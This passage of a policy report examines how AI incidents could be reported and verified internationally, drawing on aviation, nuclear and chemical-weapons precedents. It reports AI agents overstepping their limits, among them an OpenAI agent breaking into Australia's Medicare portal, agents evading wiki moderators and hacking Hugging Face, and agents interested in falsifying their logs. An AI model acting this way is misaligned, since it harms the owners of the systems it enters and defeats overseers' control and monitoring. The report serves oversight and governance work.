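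Neighbouring countries detected the radioactive releases of 1986 and 2017 with their own instruments. An AI agent may leave only a few lines in a server's log, and these look like the traces of any other intrusion. Governments will therefore depend on the developer's own report much more than Sweden depended on Moscow's in 1986.

### Why air accident investigators do not assign blame

An annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind mutual recognition of aircraft certificates, requires the state where an aircraft crashes to notify the states where it was registered, designed and built, as well as the airline's home state. The state where the crash happened leads the investigation and should publish a final report within 12 months if possible. The other states may send representatives to the investigation.

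Under the annex, investigations serve only to prevent further accidents, and investigators may not apportion blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors can still act separately, but they get cockpit recordings and witnesses' statements only if an authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to future investigations. A pilot who expects an admission to end up in court will say as little as possible, and investigators then lose details that could prevent the next crash.

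The United States has extended this principle to near misses. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

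Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argues that independent investigation would let AI companies learn from their mistakes as airlines do (UA.News, *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, summarising an Australian broadcaster's report). Aviation investigators control the wreckage and the flight recorders, but after an AI incident the developer usually holds the equivalent records, and OpenAI could set the limits of the outside review of the Hugging Face break-in.

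### The Medicare portal

News of an incident can travel slowly when nobody has a clear duty to report it, as Australia learned in September 2026. An OpenAI agent had been researching public spending on medicine during an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from one health agency, the agent turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

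OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal files and created a small test file. According to Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, the portal held only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

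The timeline below combines the tabled documents with dates from Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
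| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister and does not mention it | 75 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and alerts the national cybersecurity centre | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
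| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 97 |

It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, so by Australian dates OpenAI's notice came 83 days later, not 84.

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell anyone outside the company. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. It had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", he said, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Fukushima's ratings support the same conclusion. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

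The email went to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and sat there for almost 36 hours. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* prefers security email addresses for reporting flaws in other organisations' products, which makes the choice somewhat understandable. But that policy suits a bug that OpenAI's staff happen to find, and here OpenAI's own agent had broken into a government system. Kwon conceded that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and had told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

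Australia's government was also slow. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute first heard of OpenAI's email nine days after the company sent it.

### Whether any deadline applied

The only detailed deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents are European. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a different deadline for each kind of harm, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

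| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the rules.

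The Medicare breach fits the five-day class best, if it was serious enough. OpenAI would then have had to report it by 16 August, and would have been 25 days late on 10 September. Even a report on the deadline would have come 59 days after the breach, because nearly two thirds of the time between the breach and 10 September passed before OpenAI knew about it.

OpenAI probably had no such duty, however. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the AI Act's reporting duty applies to models on the European market, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* describes the model in the Medicare case as unreleased. It is also debatable whether reading statistics and file names amounts to a "serious" breach. More importantly, the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. Neither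 the Act nor the Code requires a developer to tell the victim or a government outside the EU, so OpenAI could have met every European deadline without telling Australia.

Other laws would not have helped much. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Australia is only now considering whether to require reports of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

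Britain is considering a similar reporting duty. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, warns that it might cover only the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and leave out AI companies. Under such a rule, the Medicare case would have gone unreported until September, because the victim did not know that anything had happened.

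### Proposals for an international system

Several groups want to close this gap. On 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries. The signatories ask developers to keep such models off the internet by default, and want an international body to set standards for safer forms of access. Developers would have to report to this body every security incident involving a containment failure. The body would keep a register and eventually publish the reports.

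The letter calls some of the recent incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun holds a similar view, although he did not sign the letter, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes. The case for a register holds even if poor engineering is to blame, because engineers learn from failures by collecting them. Aviation's reporting system, for example, deals mostly with engineering failures and human error.

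Regina Doherty, an Irish member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission a month earlier whether it would propose an international protocol for incidents involving advanced AI. She also wanted the subject on the agendas of the G7, the G20 and the OECD, Sada El-Balad reported. Britain could take up the idea during its G20 presidency. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants developers to report incidents promptly and plans to seek an agreement on human control of AI, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

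The Paris Declaration of November goes further than the earlier texts in one respect. Its third commitment mentions "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents, and it covers reports between companies, between governments, and between companies and governments (Government of the Netherlands). But the signatories only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing them promptly. They did not settle who reports what to whom, or by when.

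### Deciding what to report

For a reporting system to work, states would need a shared definition of an incident. The OECD has done some of this work by running a monitor of AI incidents and drawing up a common reporting framework. Freshfields explains that the EU tries to align its rules with these wherever possible. However, the monitor collects its cases from news reports, so it finds only incidents that are already public. The same is true of the independent AI Incident Database, which lists the Medicare breach as Incident 1707 but could not have listed it before Albanese spoke.

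The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as death, a breakdown of critical infrastructure or damage to property. The European Commission (2025) quotes this definition in draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, a separate category from frontier models. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system causes one event. They point to Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without anyone arranging it. The break-in by agents at Hugging Face presents the same difficulty, since hundreds of agents contributed and none caused all of it. A definition should therefore allow for a series of events and several systems.

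The scientists' term, "containment failure", fits an agent that escapes from a sealed test. It does not fit the Medicare agent, which was researching on the web as its task required and went wrong when it got past a block on somebody else's server. A definition based on unauthorised access would cover both cases, and a developer can usually confirm such access from its records before anyone knows how much harm the agent did.

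Severity classes could then determine how fast the developer must act. The classes and time limits in this table are illustrative and don't come from any existing agreement.

| Class | What happened | Example from 2026 | First notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent gets past a control inside the developer's own systems | Agents gain administrator rights over OpenAI's internal software store | Monthly summary |
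| 2 | An agent enters someone else's system and does little damage | Medicare portal | 48 hours |
| 3 | Agents steal credentials or take over several outside systems | Hugging Face | 24 hours |
| 4 | An agent disrupts an essential service or causes a death, or the developer cannot stop it | No confirmed case | At once |

OpenAI's notice to New South Wales suggests that a 48-hour deadline is feasible. The developer would assign a provisional class and correct it later, as Japan did with its ratings. Uncertainty about the class would not excuse a late notice.

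The reporting deadline should run from when the developer has good reason to suspect its own system, even if it has not confirmed this. Because a deadline that starts with awareness gives companies a reason not to look, developers should also have to keep records of what their agents do and search them within a fixed time. The Commission expects developers to continuously collect information about the events leading up to an incident because it is easily lost or overwritten, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it still had the records from June. If a rule had required a search within two weeks, followed by notice within 48 hours, Australia would have been notified by about 4 July.

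### Who receives the report and who else hears of it

States report nuclear accidents to one another, but the first to know of an AI incident is the system's developer, which is usually a company. The developer should notify the victim and its own government at the same time. If it could report only through its government, a political quarrel between two countries could delay the warning. Each country would need a contact point staffed at all hours, as the nuclear convention requires, so that reports are read promptly.

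The home government, or an international office, would then warn other states that may be affected, including every country where an agent interacted with a system and those that use the same vulnerable software. Kwon said at the inquiry that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A hospital or university that gets such a notice may not know that its neighbours received one too, but a government that sees all the notices could recognise a pattern. The warning should contain what a recipient needs to search its own systems, such as the addresses the agents used and the weakness they exploited.

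The EU's AI Act treats incident reports as confidential, but it already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Such an agreement with Australia would have let the Commission lawfully pass on a report about the Medicare portal. The United States and China announced their own incident channel in September.

The public could learn within weeks that an incident had occurred, how severe it was and whose model caused it. The technical details can wait until the victim has fixed the weakness. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and the same limit would be reasonable here. Without a limit, the details that the scientists want published "eventually" might never be released.

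### Reports that help attackers

A collection of incident reports would expose weaknesses in government systems and in developers' safeguards, so an international office that held one would be an attractive target for spies. States might also withhold reports that embarrass them or reveal how their networks are built.

Much of the danger of reporting depends on what the report contains and when it arrives. A first notice can identify the victim, the date and the type of access without explaining the method, which only the victim and those with the same software need to know. Staying silent is also risky. The Medicare portal stayed open to the same attack for almost three months, and a criminal could have found the weakness just as the agent did.

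### Companies that do not report

Under-reporting is the greater problem, as OpenAI's handling of another incident shows. In the spring and summer of 2026, its agents used a German wiki as a message board. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others, Fortune (2026) reports. Outside researchers made the episode public in September. They inferred that OpenAI probably knew about it, because the agents' activity had stopped abruptly after visitors with links to the company looked at the site. OpenAI has since filed a report with the EU.

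OpenAI said that it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment and the Hugging Face incident as a security matter. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction but disputes the company's claim that there is no clear standard for reporting misalignment, because OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice. OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*).

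A simple calculation shows how strong the temptation to stay silent can be. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $R$ in reputation and legal trouble. If the company stays silent, there is a probability $q$ that the incident comes out anyway, and the company then pays $R$ plus a penalty $F$ for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper only if

$$R < q(R+F), \quad\text{that is,}\quad F > R\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

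If reporting an incident costs €20m and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it, on top of the €20m, has to exceed €180m to make reporting the cheaper choice. At a 30% chance of discovery, about €47m is enough. Governments can therefore encourage reporting by raising the penalty, lowering the cost of reporting, or making discovery more likely.

Aviation makes reporting less risky for pilots by letting them report to NASA, which cannot fine them. The European Commission has taken a step in this direction by making clear, in its legal notes on the AI Act, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the AI Office, which receives the reports, can also fine the developer. Developers would probably be more candid with a separate investigating body if regulators could not use its findings as evidence. This protection would need to exclude deliberate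 acts and concealment. Australia is meanwhile examining whether OpenAI broke the law. Such an inquiry is legitimate, but company lawyers will advise staff to say less while it lasts.

Employees can make discovery more likely. People inside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach weeks before anyone outside did. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives staff an internal channel for AI safety concerns and encourages early reporting, but those reports go only to the company, which may prefer silence. The secure channels that governments promised in Paris would let employees go directly to the authorities. Under the declaration, these channels are for concerns about systemic risks held on reasonable grounds, so an engineer would not need proof. Protection has to apply where the employee works, because European rules against retaliation are of little use to someone dismissed in San Francisco.

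### Where a near miss begins

AI agents constantly run into blocked pages and failed logins, and a duty to report every one would overwhelm the recipients. OpenAI's search for past incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. The EU's AI Office is too small to search records on that scale.

A workable dividing line is whether the agent got past a control. An agent that meets a refusal and stops has behaved correctly. If it tries another way in and fails, the attempt belongs in the developer's own records, and in the monthly summary if it happens often. If it succeeds, the developer has an incident to report, even if the agent took nothing of value. Some cases will remain unclear, such as when an agent uses a password left on a public page. Aviation has never drawn a perfect line either, so NASA accepts any report and has analysts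 pick out the ones that matter.

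## Checking that the rules are kept, and the example of nuclear and chemical inspections

Incident reports contain only what developers have noticed and decided to disclose. If governments agreed to limit what developers may build or how they may use it, each would want to know whether the others were complying. Checking this is called verification, and none of the declarations on frontier AI provides for it. Nuclear inspectors work inside the plants they check, but Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official, points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work.

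### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The IAEA uses a system of accounting and inspections, called nuclear safeguards, to check that these states do not divert material from power stations and laboratories to weapons.

A state first declares all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and takes stock about once a year. Inspectors work out how much material is missing from the books:

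$$\text{MUF}=B+R-S-E$$

Material unaccounted for is $\text{MUF} = B + R - S - E$, where $B$ is the stock at the beginning, $R$ is what the plant received or produced, $S$ is what it shipped out or used up, and $E$ is the stock at the end. A power station handles its fuel in sealed assemblies, so inspectors can count them and nothing should be missing. A plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium is much harder to check. If it handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, a gap of 80 kg could be a theft or a measurement error.

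Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency attach seals to containers and doors at nuclear plants, which show whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras that record between visits. When they visit, they compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, measure a random sample, and check the seals and recordings. The agency then compares the results with other information, such as satellite images. If it cannot explain a discrepancy, its director general reports to a board of 35 governments, which can call on the state to correct the problem and refer the case to the UN Security Council. Inspectors cannot punish anyone or close a plant.

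Nuclear inspections have fixed targets for how much missing material they should detect and how quickly. The amount, called a "significant quantity", is roughly enough material for a state to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The time allowed for detection is based on how quickly the state could turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detecting a diversion |
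|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

By this measure, the 80 kg that might be missing from the plutonium plant is enough for ten bombs, so inspectors don't rely on the accounts alone.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

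Iraq belonged to the treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year. They found the declared material in place. In other buildings on the same site, which Iraq had not declared and inspectors had no routine right to enter, scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

The programme became known after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council forced it to admit inspectors anywhere. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described equipment that few foreign experts expected, giant electromagnetic separators of a type the United States had used in the 1940s. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the separators away from a base near Falluja while guards fired over their heads.

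The accounting had worked only for what Iraq had declared. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol to address this weakness. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its production of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection, and may wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. Iran had been applying it without ratifying it, but stopped in February 2021.

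### Chemical weapons with inspectors, biological weapons without

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 parties to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them in the presence of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the roughly 72,000 tonnes that states had declared. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories, because many ingredients of nerve agents have civilian uses.

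Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in another party's territory, and the other party cannot refuse. No state has ever demanded one. A government that did so would risk retaliation, and embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing.

Inspectors can verify that a state destroyed the weapons it declared, but this does not prove that it declared them all. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent, a type Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

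The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, signed it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. They learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

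Negotiators then spent years drafting an inspection system. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Biology is harder to inspect than chemistry because a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial.

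### Counting chips

Verification of frontier AI could cover training details, safety measures, a model's behaviour, its use and its computing resources, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency. Only computing resources are physical things that inspectors can count. The number of chips a training run needs is

$$N=\frac{C}{r\,u\,T}$$

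where $C$ is the total calculation, $r$ the speed of one chip, $u$ the share of that speed the run actually uses, and $T$ the time in seconds. Take a run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, fifty times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Suppose each chip can do $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, the run uses 40% of that, and training lasts 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

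$$N=\frac{5\times10^{26}}{10^{15}\times0.4\times7.776\times10^{6}}\approx 160{,}000$$

It is hard to hide that many chips. At about 1.4 kW each, including cooling, they draw about 225 MW, roughly the average consumption of half a million European households. At an assumed $30,000 each, they cost nearly $5bn, and only a few companies can design or manufacture them. Satellite images can show the buildings and cooling equipment, the grid operator knows about the connection, and the supplier knows who placed the order.

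A later training run that produces an equally capable model may be much harder to notice. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. The table assumes that this trend continues and that chips double in speed every two years.

| When the run takes place | FLOP needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Chips for a one-year run |
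|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $5\times10^{26}$ | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| In two years | $6.3\times10^{25}$ | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| In four years | $7.8\times10^{24}$ | 630 | 155 |

Six hundred chips would fit into a corner of a commercial data centre, and the run would fall below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The estimate is uncertain, but even at the slow end of Epoch's range, where the requirement halves every 14 months, a 90-day run in four years' time would take about 3,700 chips, which is still too few to detect by satellite.

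Counting chips is therefore most useful for spotting whoever reaches a new level of ability first. It gives governments a few years' warning before others can reach the same level undetected. The warning would be shorter if developers learned to spread one training run across many small sites without losing much efficiency. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that they will, and concludes that rules would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

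### Finding out what the chips are doing

A satellite image can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early solution. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in its memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove to an inspector where a snapshot came from. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the system. Home computers would be exempt.

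Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a country has registered 4 million chips and someone uses 160,000 of them, or 4%, for a forbidden run. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those chips, inspectors need to check about $3/0.04$, or 75, at random, by the same calculation as for rare behaviour in tests. If the run uses only 630 chips, they need to check about 19,000, which is feasible if software does the checking. But a sample drawn from the register cannot include unregistered chips, and inspectors in Iraq made the mistake of checking only what had been declared.

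In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker compared the verification of nuclear agreements with that of possible AI treaties. He found plausible similarities, such as the need to count items with both civilian and military uses across a whole country while protecting secrets from well-resourced opponents. The main difference was political. States treated AI as a fairly low security priority, so they were probably less willing to pay for costly inspections. He expected this to change if the risks became more pressing.

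Baker was also the lead author of a much more detailed working paper from the research organisation RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). It separates checking declared uses of chips from finding undeclared ones, and describes six methods that could each contribute to both tasks.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records its own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; the supplier may be untrustworthy |
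| Network taps | A device that both sides have vetted reads the traffic between chips and compares it with the declared use | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors repeat parts of the declared work and check that it adds up to the data centre's total | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
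| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard for other countries to check |

The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues believe a state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. Their scope is also limited to operations that use thousands of chips for several months.

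Researchers disagree about how far verification can rely on human sources. Baker and colleagues think that any one of the six methods, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Harack and colleagues consider staff too unreliable for an agreement to depend mainly on them. The Soviet biological programme supports Harack and colleagues' view, since it employed thousands of people and ran for well over a decade before Pasechnik defected. Employees of an American AI company can speak more freely than Soviet scientists could, at least if the law protects them, but staff in a Chinese military laboratory would take a far greater risk. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that legal protection for the Americans might attract a veto-proof majority in the new US Congress, though he calls the evidence unclear.

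Harack and colleagues also estimate that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, for example in a joint research centre, but would need five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on what data centres compute. Redesigned chips would take several years to reach the market. Network devices might take only months to build and install, although the researchers say the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are unknown. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years.

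More recent work has not changed this picture much. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the nuclear agency's methods for possible use in AI. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology would let the two countries slow AI development together without naive trust, and asks governments to support its development. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points to a more basic obstacle. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm against an objective standard, whereas no comparable method can reveal a model's harmful behaviour in advance. Techniques for reading a model's inner workings do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

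### Evaluators stationed inside the companies

Several governments and companies want to place independent evaluators inside AI laboratories. Hungary published an informal discussion paper in October 2026 that proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team of experts from the EU. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), its members could take part while a company is still developing and testing a model, assess the risks, and slow or stop the work if necessary. Newsbomb reports that frontier laboratories would be required to have evaluators present. The evaluators would have security clearance and governments would vet them in advance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary's paper also proposes national contact points for developers that lose control of a model.

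The Hungarian team would have far more power than nuclear inspectors, who can only report. It would need a new European law, because the AI Act does not cover research before release. It also could not work in California without American consent, though the EU could press for access by making access a condition of selling models in Europe.

The companies have offered something similar on their own terms. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to verify safety measures. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. In the voluntary White House accord, these two companies, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia accepted outside assessments of their safety practices. The assessors report to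 a committee of the company's own board, whereas nuclear inspectors' findings go to a board of governments, making it much harder for the inspected party to conceal a bad result.

Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, told the news agency MTI that voluntary pledges are not enough and that governments must take them over. The way evaluators are paid supports his view. They sign contracts with the companies they assess, as the Californian legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), so an evaluator who writes a damning report may lose a client. California has passed laws that set standards for verification organisations and create a register of evaluators, and Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to advise on whether evaluators inside frontier companies should be compulsory.

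A public body could remove the financial conflict by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the evaluators itself. The IAEA, for instance, pays its own inspectors. They still are not fully independent of the state they inspect, because it can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023. Fladgate mentions Elon Musk's idea that competing laboratories should test one another's models. Competitors would have the skill and a motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them and to learn trade secrets.

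Rival powers have accepted resident inspectors before. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what left it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

Resident evaluators at OpenAI might not have prevented the July break-in, since the company's own staff had found the message board in June and let the test continue. Outsiders would have made a difference only if they had judged the danger better than the staff did and had someone outside the company to tell. Evaluators could be more useful for checking beforehand that safety measures work, for example by testing an automatic kill switch. According to Fladgate, one such switch failed during an incident on 20 September, and a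 model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

### Behaviour, internal use and copies

Autonomous systems are harder to verify than nuclear material because the danger comes from using them as well as from training them. An agent can do damage during testing or internal use, long before anyone sells it, and such use may involve few chips for a short time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated on their message board for less than a week, so Baker and colleagues' methods, which would cover large operations lasting months, probably would not cover the attack.

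Inspectors could try to account for computing as they do for plutonium, by subtracting all declared uses from the chip-hours available. In a data centre with 160,000 chips, a 1% error equals 1,600 chips running all the time. If each copy of a model occupies eight chips and can serve ten agents at once, those chips could run 2,000 agents, more than the roughly 1,200 that used the message board in July. A group of that size could attack another company while the account still balanced to within 1%.

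Accounting does not help detect stolen or hidden copies of a model. If someone removes 8 kg of plutonium, the stock falls by 8 kg, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transmit in about 13 minutes. In this respect a model is more like the vial of bacteria than like uranium. Inspectors could watch the known copies being destroyed, as OPCW inspectors watched states destroy nerve gas, but this would not prove that no others existed.

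Inspectors also cannot certify a model's behaviour just by testing it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to many interacting agents.

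Checking the controls around the agents is more practical. A developer could declare how many agents it runs internally, what they may access and who monitors them. Inspectors could compare this declaration with the company's computing records, try to escape the test environment themselves, and order an unannounced shutdown to see how long it takes. They would also need logs they can trust, since some of the July agents had shown an interest in falsifying theirs.

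Cryptography can protect the logs from undetected changes. A cryptographic commitment is a short string calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but any later change to the file produces a different string. If the developer's system sent a commitment for its logs to an outside body every few minutes, neither an agent nor an employee could rewrite old logs unnoticed. The commitments would not show whether the logs were complete in the first place, so inspectors would still have to check that every agent's actions are logged.

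### Secrets

States and companies may refuse inspections because they fear for their secrets. A frontier model is worth billions of dollars, and an inspector who can examine it thoroughly may be able to steal it. Governments also use AI for intelligence and military work that they would never show a rival. Concern about secrets also helped defeat the inspection system for biological weapons in 2001. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as proof that the other side is following the rules while both sides' most important secrets stay safe.

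Earlier treaties helped protect secrets by limiting what inspectors could see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory may cover equipment that has nothing to do with the inspection. American inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one of similar size. They used an X-ray machine that imaged only a section of the missile inside its container, which was enough to tell the two apart without revealing the whole design.

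Harack and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI. The developer's hardware produces a cryptographic commitment to the model, its code and its training data. Later the developer loads the real files into a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitment, run the inspecting state's tests, and release only the results. This keeps the model secret from the inspecting state and the tests secret from the developer, which therefore cannot train the model to pass them.

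This depends on both sides trusting the hardware. Some leading chips can already process data that their operator cannot read, but a Chinese inspector would have to believe that an American chip does only what its maker claims. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the complete structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Simpler devices outside the chip are easier to trust, because the two sides could build them together in older factories. A neutral data centre would also be an obvious target for spies, because it would hold several countries' best models.

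Baker and colleagues warn that even successful inspections could slow innovation and concentrate information and power in whoever runs them. They suggest limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses a verification device to enforce a rule, for instance by switching off chips.

Military use is the hardest part of the objection. Nuclear safeguards avoid it because the treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA. An AI agreement with the same exception would leave out some of the most sensitive systems in the two countries that matter most. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors could one day visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. That would make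 civilian models easier to inspect, but an army could still run a copy of one on its own computers.

American negotiators in the 1980s wanted to detect any violation that mattered militarily in time to respond, but they did not insist on catching every one. Monthly checks might meet that standard for a forbidden training run that takes 90 days. But an agent that escapes can copy itself or break into a hospital's computers within hours, so inspectors would have to check the agent's isolation, monitoring and off switch before the developer starts running it.

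## What a new international body could do, and how such bodies were founded

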